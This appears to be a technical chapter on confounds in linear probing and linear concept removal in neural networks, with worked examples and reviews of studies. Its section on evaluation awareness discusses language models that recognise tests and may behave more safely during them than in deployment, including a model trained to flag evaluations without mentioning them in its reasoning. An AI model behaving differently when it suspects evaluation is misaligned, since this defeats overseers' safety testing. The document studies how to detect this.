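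Even with balanced data, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about the locations of cities after Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from the activations. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth only within a topic, so they gave every topic equal weight in the fitting. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, later found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

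The two directions of regression are easy to confuse. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method of Bürger and colleagues as a least-squares regression of the truth labels on the activations, but the method regresses the activations on the labels. The regression described would produce a decoder instead of t_G. In the two-unit example, it would give (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

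### Removal by repeated projection

Researchers may want to remove a direction instead of studying it, either to stop a classifier from relying on a feature such as gender or to see how the network behaves without that feature. Linear concept removal edits the activations so that no linear probe can recover the feature.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats two steps:

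1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the activations.
2. Subtract from the activations their component along the classifier's weights.

One round of INLP is often not enough, because a new classifier can still recover the feature from what is left. In the two-unit example, the decoder's weights are (1, −1), and subtracting the component in that direction leaves both units equal to d + s/2. A new decoder can still explain 20% of the signal's variance. That decoder gives both units the same weight, so the second round sets all activations to zero, which removes the disturbance along with the signal.

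This trouble arises because INLP subtracts along the decoder's weights, while the signal lies along the pattern. Subtracting the component along the pattern (1, 0) removes the signal in one round and leaves the activations (0, d), which contain only the disturbance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes this method for binary features, using the difference between class means as the direction. In tests on word embeddings, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

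### The smallest sufficient edit

*LEACE* (2023) works out exactly what an edit must achieve. It proves that three statements about a categorical feature are equivalent:

- No linear probe can predict the feature better than a constant guess, for any convex loss function.
- The average activations are the same for every category.
- Every unit has zero covariance with every column of the feature.

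Part of the proof is that, with a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss within a category is at least as high as its loss at that category's average activations. So if all the categories have the same average activations, the probe can do no better than making the same guess for every input.

Many edits meet this condition. The method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared change:

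r(a) = a − W⁺QW(a − ā)

Here ā is the average activation. The matrix W "whitens" the activations, making them uncorrelated with equal variance, and W⁺ reverses this. Q is the perpendicular projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the feature.

For a single numerical or binary feature, the formula simplifies to

r(a) = a − p f̂

where f̂ is the output of the least-squares decoder, measured from its mean, and p is its pattern. LEACE thus uses the decoder to estimate how much of the feature is present and the pattern to decide what to subtract. In the two-unit example, it subtracts a₁ − a₂ = s from a₁ and leaves (d, d). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for the projection that leaves (0, d). The residual method would subtract the encoding model's prediction from the true label instead, so it would need a label for every new input. LEACE needs labels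 only for fitting.

To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT, LEACE eliminated 17 of the layer's 768 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP eliminated 360. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) therefore recommends either LEACE or the projection along the difference in means for experiments that remove a feature to test its influence.

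LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes on the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image networks to remove facial attributes such as smiling. Linear probes trained on the edited activations had an average AUC of 0.54–0.55 on new photographs, slightly above chance. Nonlinear probes reached 0.86–0.90, so most of the information remained in nonlinear form.

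### What removal does to a correlated feature

Even a perfect linear edit affects other features if they are correlated with the one it removes. In the example with two binary features, LEACE removes f₁ by subtracting f₁(v₁ + rv₂) from the activations, which leaves

(f₂ − rf₁)v₂

The remaining activations contain only the part of f₂ that f₁ does not predict. With r = 0.8, a linear regression on them explains only 36% of the variance of f₂, although the original activations determined f₂ completely. The table shows what happens to each kind of input.

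| f₁ | f₂ | Share of inputs | Multiple of v₂ before | Multiple of v₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 1 | 1.8 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

For 90% of inputs, the activations for the two values of f₂ used to be 2 units apart and are now only 0.4 apart, so a little noise would be enough to confuse them. The activations also still carry information about f₁. Among inputs with f₂ = +1, the activation is 0.2 or 1.8 depending on f₁, so anyone who knows f₂ can read off f₁ perfectly. The average activation for each value of f₁ is zero only because the contributions from inputs with f₂ = +1 and f₂ = −1 cancel out.

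The biography experiment in *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and then used them to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158. A gap can remain because it compares women and men within each profession, while the edit makes their average activations equal only across all professions combined.

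### When the probe itself relies on the correlated feature

INLP does additional damage because it depends on a trained classifier. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when this doesn't improve its accuracy. The proof assumes that some units in the activations depend only on the unwanted feature and predict it perfectly, while others depend only on the main task. The probe is a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest inputs on either side. If those inputs also differ in the task units, giving weight to the task units too moves the boundary further from the inputs, so the probe uses both sets of units.

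Projecting along such a tilted direction mixes the two sets of units, and later rounds cannot undo this. With enough rounds, INLP can remove everything.

Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences on classifiers that did not rely on the unwanted feature, because each was trained only on inputs with the same value of that feature. An ideal removal method would leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted feature was the presence of words like "never" and "nobody", which are more common in contradictions. INLP eventually reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever contradiction and the presence of these words were correlated in the data used for removal, but not when they were uncorrelated. On two collections of tweets, where the unwanted features were the author's gender and race, accuracy after INLP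 was below 60% in the correlated cases.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. On artificial text in which the labels agreed for 80% of inputs, the classifier's accuracy began to fall after about seven rounds. By then, changing the unwanted feature in the text shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began. Even without a correlation, repeated projection eventually reduced accuracy on the artificial text to chance, though more slowly.

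LEACE avoids the repeated rounds and the tilted boundary because it uses covariances instead of a max-margin classifier, but it still removes the part of f₂ that f₁ predicts.

### Preserving the correlated feature

Newer methods also take the feature worth keeping into account. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, estimate the directions of both features together and remove only the unwanted ones. A later method, SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) present in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, looks for a linear edit M that satisfies two conditions:

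M Cov(a, f₁) = 0 and M Cov(a, f₂) = Cov(a, f₂)

The first condition is the same as LEACE's, and the second keeps the covariance of every unit with f₂ exactly as it was. In the example with two binary features, the result is

(f₂ − rf₁)(rv₁ + v₂) / (1 − r²)

This has the right covariance with f₂, but the only information in it is f₂ − rf₁, as after LEACE. SPLINCE multiplies f₂ − rf₁ by 1/(1 − r²), which is 2.78 when r is 0.8, and moves it to another direction.

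Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two edits remove the same directions, a linear model retrained without a penalty on the edited activations makes the same predictions after either edit. For a binary feature, LEACE and SPLINCE remove the same direction. SPLINCE therefore has an advantage only in other situations, such as when the later layers are left unchanged or when the retrained model has a ridge penalty, which favours high-variance information.

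He and colleagues prove that no choice of edit can escape the underlying conflict. The covariance between the activations and f₁ has two parts:

Cov(a, f₁) = average covariance within the groups of f₂ + covariance between the groups of f₂

Removing f₁ in the usual way makes its total covariance with the activations zero. But if f₁ and f₂ are correlated and the average activations still differ between the groups of f₂, the between-group part of that covariance is nonzero. The within-group part must cancel it, so f₁ remains linearly detectable in at least one group. A linear edit can therefore hide f₁ in the data as a whole, hide it within each group, or keep f₂ linearly readable, but not all three.

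The paper's own method, TC-LEACE, applies LEACE to the covariances within each group of inputs with the same f₂, so it doesn't hide f₁ in the data as a whole. In the example, these covariances lie along v₁ alone rather than v₁ + rv₂, and removing them leaves f₂(rv₁ + v₂), which depends only on f₂. A probe could still guess f₁ correctly for 90% of inputs, but only because f₂ predicts f₁ that well.

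He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The feature to keep was a collapsed lung, and the feature to remove was a chest tube, which treats it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without a tube. The table gives the AUC of probes on the activations of RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays.

| Probe | Before removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
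| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's score for detecting a collapsed lung by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042. After LEACE, this probe was worse at detecting a collapsed lung when a tube was present, which corresponds to the small values for the most common inputs in the example. LEACE hid the tube better than TC-LEACE across all images, but the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. Among images with the same diagnosis, the two methods hid the tube about equally well. Neither brought the AUC for detecting it close to 0.5, largely because nonlinear probes could still find it.

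The benefit of TC-LEACE depends on a strong correlation. In a test on 85 pairs of face attributes, it clearly reduced the damage only for the most strongly associated third of the pairs. For the most weakly associated third, it did very slightly more damage than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one.

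## Breaking the correlation by designing the data

TC-LEACE could tell a chest tube from a collapsed lung because some X-rays showed one without the other. If two features always occur together, no regression can separate them. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ are each +1 or −1, that a unit's activation is

a = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

and that f₁ = f₂ for every input. The activation is then (w₁ + w₂)f₁, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 1, the weights could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4, and the predictions would be the same. Ridge regression would simply split the sum equally.

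Decoding has the same problem. The labels for f₁ and f₂ are identical, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Conditional probing would give a score of zero, because a baseline that contains f₂ already predicts f₁ perfectly. Separating the features requires inputs in which they differ.

### Crossed designs, matched samples and minimal pairs

A few exceptions make the weights unique but don't allow a precise estimate of them. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each feature is +1 for half of them, and the two features agree on 980. Their correlation is 0.96 and the variance inflation factor is 12.8, so these inputs determine w₁ only as precisely as 78 inputs with uncorrelated features would.

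A crossed design contains every combination of the features, ideally in equal numbers so that the features are uncorrelated. Bürger and colleagues used this design with statements that were either true or false and either affirmative or negated. A crossed design can also reveal an interaction between the features because their product f₁f₂ varies, whereas it is always 1 when the features always agree.

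Researchers can instead select matched samples from existing data, so that two groups of inputs have the same distribution of a confound such as length. This can discard most of the data. If the 20 exceptions in the example divide evenly between the two kinds of disagreement, a balanced selection has only 10 inputs for each of the four combinations, or 40 in total. Matching also controls only the properties that the researcher thought to match.

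A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's cancels whatever the two have in common, but not the properties that change along with grammaticality, such as the form of the verb or the probability of the sentence. Researchers therefore combine many kinds of pairs, hoping that these other differences vary from one kind to the next.

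### Evaluation context and benchmark format

Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves more safely during tests than in ordinary use (deployment), the test results are misleading. Several groups have therefore used linear probes to look for evaluation awareness.

The usual probe learns to distinguish benchmark questions from messages that people sent to a chatbot. The two differ in both context and format. Benchmark questions have a fixed layout, often with lettered answer options, while users write freely. Context and format always vary together in such data, so the probe could learn either.

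To separate context from format, Devbunova (2026) crossed them in four groups of prompts in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* The benchmark questions came from the multiple-choice tests MMLU and ARC and from GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The user messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova selected 1,076 messages that matched the benchmark questions in length, then had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the suitable ones as benchmark questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning.

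Devbunova trained the standard probe on only the original benchmark questions and the casual user messages. Devbunova trained the crossed probe on 80% of the prompts in all four groups and tested it on the rest. Both probes used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

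| Context | Format | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Casual | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment | Casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified nearly every prompt by its format. Formal language was not the cause, because the probe flagged almost none of the user messages that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in an academic tone without a fixed layout. The other layers gave nearly the same results.

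The 94.5% figure is strong evidence that the standard probe does not track where a prompt came from. It is less clear whether the probe tracks the network's own assessment of the prompt. Llama has no access to a prompt's origin, and a user's history question looks like an exam question once it has four answer options, so the network could reasonably classify it as a test.

### Whether the crossed probe learned the source

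The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret because a prompt's source is still confounded with its context. Every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT, and no evaluation prompt did. The probe could therefore have learned to detect ShareGPT's topics, or the other datasets, rather than evaluation itself.

The casual evaluation prompts make this likely. The dialogues in *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) are based on English listening exams for Chinese students. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each, which removes the reasoning task, and described the result as a proxy. An opening line gives little indication of a test, so the standard probe's 0.0% for this group may not be an error. The crossed probe's 100% is more surprising. The opening lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the two groups used for the standard probe.

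With thousands of units and only four distinct groups of prompts, a linear probe can usually separate any two groups from the other two, even if the groups in each pair have nothing in common. One check would be to train a probe on a meaningless division, with the original benchmark questions and the casual user messages on one side and the remaining two groups on the other. If that probe were nearly as accurate as the crossed probe, the crossed probe's accuracy would be no evidence of a shared representation of context.

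A test on new sources would be more direct, because the 20% of prompts that Devbunova held out came from the same sources as the training data. In the closest thing to such a test, the crossed probe classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. This result is discouraging, but the prompts are harmful requests that read much like messages from a malicious user, so a probe for the network's own impression could also miss them.

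*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used the same four groups to test 32 models by asking them directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation. The best model had an AUC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, although it had reached 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. Its answers were therefore no better than chance, even though its activations allowed almost perfect classification. The activations might represent whether a prompt comes from an evaluation without the answers reflecting it, but a probe that recognises datasets would produce the same gap.

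Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on separate pairs of evaluation and deployment prompts, so the probes could not have learned the four sources, and then tested them on these prompts. In ten Gemma models, these probes had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.75 at the best layer. This is better evidence of a signal that does not depend on format, but the signal is modest. Choosing the best of up to 47 layers raises the score, and the average AUC over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60.

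### Matched pairs and their wording

Such probes usually come from minimal pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The direction for each layer was the average difference in activations between the two prompts. In all six models tested, the direction separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But it hardly predicted whether a model would mention being under evaluation, with correlations always below 0.19 in absolute value.

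Unlike the training pairs, the test prompts weren't matched. The evaluation prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and the deployment prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. A direction that partly reflects format or topic could also separate the two sets.

Even perfectly matched pairs do not control for the wording that announces the evaluation. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six of presenting it as deployment. Pairing each evaluation wording with each deployment wording gave 36 directions for each model. The task text was byte-identical, so the directions could differ only because of the wording.

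Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995), while directions from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Within one pair, the wording and the concept are perfectly correlated, so the difference in means contains the full effect of both.

Noël then scored the directions on a standard set of 400 prompts to see whether larger models are more aware of evaluation, a question on which two earlier studies had disagreed. For four models from the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 pairs of wordings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.988 to 0.939. A correlation over four models is unstable, but two other model families also had correlations of both signs, and each wording's trend was similar when Noël scored it on a different half of the prompts. The choice of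 model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

Adding more wordings can correct this, because their side effects partly average out, but adding more test prompts cannot. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine or ten pairs of wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. If they differ as much as Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of pairs would be enough.

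The 400 test prompts are themselves confounded. The "testing" prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993. Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on this set and found that the AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher after changes to the prompts that sharply reduced the model's own accuracy. They concluded that the internal representation persists even when the model's behaviour breaks down. But these changes added the same text before or after every prompt and left the differences in vocabulary intact, so a probe that relied on vocabulary would also have kept a high AUC.

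### Labels from the model itself

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol labels each prompt by whether the model recognised it as a test, which a label based on the prompt's source does not show. With these labels, the paper could compare prompts from the same dataset, which removes the confound with source.

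The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench requests, so the prompt's format evidently has a large effect on how often the model produces it. Instructions also have an effect. When they said that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in this comparison. The training may have strengthened the link with format, because Donnelly and colleagues kept only benchmark prompts that had already produced the symbol and WildChat prompts that had not.

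They then tried to predict the symbol with ten linear probes built on the original model, using activations from just before the model began its reasoning. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four datasets. The four probes built from pairs of evaluation and deployment prompts had median AUCs of 0.45 to 0.56, close to chance. The probes may have done poorly partly because further training had changed the model they were applied to.

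Comparing prompts within one dataset does not remove every confound. In the BBH benchmark, every prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. One of the four directions reached an AUC of 0.931 on BBH but was at or below chance on the other three datasets.

### Holding out a whole corpus

When researchers cannot cross two features, they can at least test whether a probe depends on the correlation between them by applying the probe to data from a new source. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) does this for language proficiency. It uses 6,049 texts by language learners, from nine corpora in seven languages, rated from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). The probes predict these ratings from the activations of seven text-embedding networks.

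They scored the predictions by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The average was 0.587 when the training and test texts came from the same corpora, and fell to 0.379 when the test texts came from a corpus held out of training.

In these data, a probe could predict a text's level partly by recognising which corpus it came from. Only 2 of the 806 texts in the Italian corpus were rated above B1, while only 1 of the 488 texts in one of the English corpora was rated below B1. A probe that identified Italian could therefore rule out the higher levels without using information about the quality of the writing. Topics and rating methods also differed between corpora.

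The drop reflects more than the shortcut. A baseline using only text length, average sentence length and average word length also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336, so some of the loss comes from the new corpora being harder to rate. The probes' advantage over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. For five of the nine corpora, holding out the corpus also removed all the training texts in its language, and a probe could fail on a new language even if it had learned proficiency properly in the others. Separating these explanations would require a crossed design, in which learners at every level write about the same topics in each language.

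### Grammaticality and string probability

Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones. Conditional probing can control for this confound after the fact. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) instead changed the sentences used to train the probe.

Li and Kim's probe was the difference between a language model's average activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They tested it on 25 models, and counted it as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels and beat them by at least 5 points. Probes fitted to examples from linguistics papers and a textbook succeeded on between 13% and 94% of 67 datasets of minimal pairs, depending on the model, and generally did better on larger models. For some datasets, Li and Kim also fitted probes at the word where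 the error becomes apparent and at the word before it. These probes succeeded at the error but not before it, as they should if they detect grammaticality.

To decorrelate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim fitted each probe to datasets other than the one they tested it on, and chose the sentences in three ways.

| Condition | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
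| Baseline | Any | Any |
| Favour | From the most probable 20% | From the least probable 20% |
| Counter | From the least probable 20% | From the most probable 20% |

A probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong direction in the Counter condition and should then score at or below chance on ordinary sentences. But the largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 points, and some models improved by up to 6.12 points. The Favour condition, which strengthens the correlation, changed accuracy by between −2.61 and 1.53 points.

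The probes were not very accurate to begin with. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy on English, where chance is 50%. A probe at this level would lose about a fifth of its advantage over chance if its accuracy fell by 3.19 points.

The Counter condition also leaves a related confound. The probability of a sentence depends on its length and on how common its words are, so a short ungrammatical sentence of common words can be among the most probable 20% and still be less probable than its corrected version. The probe could be detecting the drop in probability at the error. Ruling that out would require ungrammatical sentences to which the model assigns a higher probability than to their corrected versions.

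Li and Kim crossed plausibility with grammaticality, using a collection of datasets that has a plausible and an implausible version of each kind of sentence, both with grammatical and ungrammatical examples. Grammaticality probes fitted to plausible sentences lost only 1.06 points on average when tested on implausible ones. Probes that mainly detected whether something was wrong with a sentence would have done much worse, because something is wrong with every implausible sentence.

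### Nonsense words

An earlier study, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021), went further and removed almost all meaning from the sentences. It examined probes that reconstruct a sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to the words it depends on. Meaning is a confound because it helps predict these links. For example, a reader who sees "dog", "bone" and "chewed" can guess that "dog" is the subject without knowing any grammar.

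They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary English sentences with invented words with matching endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The syntax trees stayed the same. They trained the probes on normal sentences and tested them on both versions.

The percentage of links that one probe identified correctly fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined static word embeddings with each word's position. A second probe predicted the distance between words in the tree, and its score was the correlation between predicted and actual distances. On this score, BERT's lead over the best simple baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to its neighbour.

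The drop has at least two possible causes. The probes may have relied on meaning, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue, or the networks may process sentences differently when some of the words were absent from their training data. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about how much syntax the networks represent. They point out that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, where meaning couldn't help, but they didn't have enough invented words for this.

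### Side effects of redesigned inputs

Rewriting can introduce new confounds. When DeepSeek-V3 turned user messages into benchmark questions for Devbunova, it sometimes included answers. Removing these changed the main result, raising the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the standard probe classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%. Subtler traces of the rewriting may remain. DeepSeek-V3 wrote only one of the four groups, so the crossed probe could have used that model's style to recognise deployment prompts in benchmark format. Having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the original benchmark questions as well would put the same traces in the evaluation prompts.

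Rewriting a prompt can change what a network does even if the meaning stays the same. Nayan and colleagues replaced test prompts with neutral paraphrases, using another language model to choose the best of three candidates. Accuracy at recognising evaluations fell significantly in 13 of 36 models and rose in some others.

Crossing features also changes how much of the variance each one explains, even if the network responds to them in the same way. Suppose a unit's activation is f₁ + f₂. If the features have a correlation of 0.8 in ordinary text, f₁ uniquely explains 10% of the unit's variance. In a crossed dataset, it uniquely explains 50%. The weights are 1 in both datasets, so a researcher can carry them over from designed inputs to natural ones, but the shares of explained variance don't carry over.

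## When the control feature is mismeasured, missing or nonlinear

Researchers who cannot redesign their inputs usually control for a confound by adding it to the regression. But the regression controls only for the columns it contains, which may measure the confound imperfectly. Part of the confound's effect then remains uncontrolled, and the weight on a correlated feature can include it. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding.

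### Why more data makes the error more certain

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem using ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people drown in pools, so sales and deaths are correlated although neither affects the other. In a simulation of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. They then replaced the temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt. These had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that only 40% of their variance came from the temperature and the rest was random error. Controlling for the ratings reduced the correlation only to 0.33, and it left a significant relationship in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

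A larger sample makes a false positive more likely, because the false contribution stays about the same size while its standard error shrinks. The table shows Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations of how often a feature that contributes nothing would be significant at the 5% level.

| Sample size | Correlation of the confound with feature and outcome | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
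| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate rises down the table even though the correlations get weaker.

A stricter significance threshold does not remove the excess false positives caused by a mismeasured control. In *Regional Admixture Mapping and Structured Association Testing*, a genetics paper, the control was an imperfect measure of ancestry. False positives were 1.4 times as frequent as they should have been at the 5% level, and 4 times as frequent at the 0.1% level. Reporting effect sizes instead doesn't help either. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the true partial correlation was 0.01, but the average estimate was 0.22.

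### A worked example

Suppose that a unit's activation depends only on word identity. For simplicity, we treat word identity as a single number whose correlation with the activation is 0.7. A grammatical feature has a correlation of 0.8 with word identity, and therefore 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with the activation. If we measure word identity perfectly, R² is 0.49 whether or not the model includes the grammatical feature, so that feature's unique variance is 0.

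Now suppose that our measure of word identity has a reliability of 0.7. Random error multiplies its correlations by √0.7, which gives 0.5857 with the activation and 0.6693 with grammar. The formula for two features then gives

R²(control) = 0.5857² = 0.343

R²(control, grammar) = (0.3430 + 0.3136 − 2 × 0.5857 × 0.5600 × 0.6693) / (1 − 0.6693²) = 0.394

unique(grammar) = 0.394 − 0.343 = 0.051

The regression wrongly attributes 0.051 of explained variance to grammar, about an eighth of the total. It also gives grammar a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.38 for the control.

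More generally, if r is the correlation of true word identity with the activation, δ its correlation with grammar and ρ the reliability of the measure, the false contribution is

[rδ(1 − ρ)]² / (1 − ρδ²)

| Reliability of the control | Unique variance wrongly credited to grammar |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | 0.051 |
| 0.4 | 0.152 |

At a reliability of 0.99, the error is negligibly small, but with 200,000 independent rows its t-value would still be almost 6. This is another reason to judge contributions in artificial networks by their size.

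Labels that look accurate can be unreliable. If two classes are equally common and a label is right 90% of the time in each, its correlation with the truth is 0.8, so it works like a control with a reliability of 0.64. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), labels with more than 90% accuracy can still bias a regression that uses them. Human judgements also contain error, and 42 of the 58 word properties that Tikhomirova and Wulff probed come from people's ratings or their performance in tasks such as recognising words.

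Measurement error can also make one property look like two. Suppose two sets of labels measure the same property, each with a reliability of 0.8, and the property correlates at 0.7 with the activation. Each set then has a unique variance of 0.044, because combining the two sets reduces the measurement error. A researcher could easily conclude that the unit represents two distinct properties.

### Static word embeddings as a lexical control

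Shen and colleagues used a static word embedding as their lexical control, so some of the unique contribution they found for syntax could come from word identity. This is an inference from Westfall and Yarkoni's argument, and neither paper tested it.

The embeddings predicted part of speech nearly 30 points less accurately than the most-frequent-tag rule usually does. The texts and tags differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this large suggests that the part-of-speech columns hold a good deal of information about word identity that the embeddings do not provide linearly. Syntax could therefore have positive unique variance even in a layer that represented only word identity.

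*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) sets out two conditions for using an embedding as a control for a text. If the confounding comes from some summary of the text, the embedding must capture that summary and have at least as many dimensions as the summary has. A layer of BERT has 768 units, so the average effects of different words on the layer can vary in up to 768 dimensions. An embedding with 100 columns can account for at most 100 of them.

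Researchers can use BERT's input layer to check the lexical control, because that layer combines the current word with its position but contains no information from the surrounding words. Apart from effects of position, any variance that part of speech uniquely explains there must arise because the lexical control is imperfect. Researchers could use that amount, instead of zero, as the baseline for later layers.

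In some studies, correcting for a mismeasured control feature would strengthen the conclusion. For example, if static embeddings measure the words imperfectly, single words probably account for more of GPT2-XL's match with brain activity than Feghhi and colleagues reported.

### One-hot words and richer controls

Using one column per word removes the measurement error, at least about which word form is present. Grammar can then make a unique contribution only through words like "book" that occur as more than one part of speech.

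Ridge regression partly undoes this. In a model with only word columns, the weight for a word that occurs n times is n/(n + λ) of the word's average effect. With a λ of 5, a word that occurs five times gets half. The noun column covers thousands of occurrences, so its weight hardly shrinks, and it picks up whatever effect the rare nouns share. For words absent from the training data, part of speech can improve the prediction even if the unit responds only to word identity. Testing only on words frequent in the training data reduces both problems.

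Regressing out a feature can leave information about it in the activations even when the labels are complete. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* used a regression with one column per phoneme to remove phoneme information from the activations of two speech networks, then tested the result with a linear probe. In most layers the probe still identified 26–29% of phonemes, compared with 11.6% for always guessing the most common one. The regression had excluded single-phoneme words to avoid removing information about whole words. Including them reduced the probe's accuracy to below 16% in layers 1 to 10.

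A richer control can bring an estimate closer to the true effect, but it also predicts the property of interest better, which leaves fewer texts in which that property varies independently. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) estimates how one property of a text affects an outcome while controlling for the rest of the text. In a test on Amazon reviews with an artificial outcome built from ten categories of words, the estimates approached the true effect as the number of other categories in the control increased from two to nine. The lack of independent variation became a problem in a comparison of two weight-loss drugs, which used Reddit posts and controlled for the text with a large embedding called MPNet. Compressing the embedding to 200 dimensions moved the estimate into the range found by a clinical trial, but every estimate in this comparison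 was too uncertain to rule out zero.

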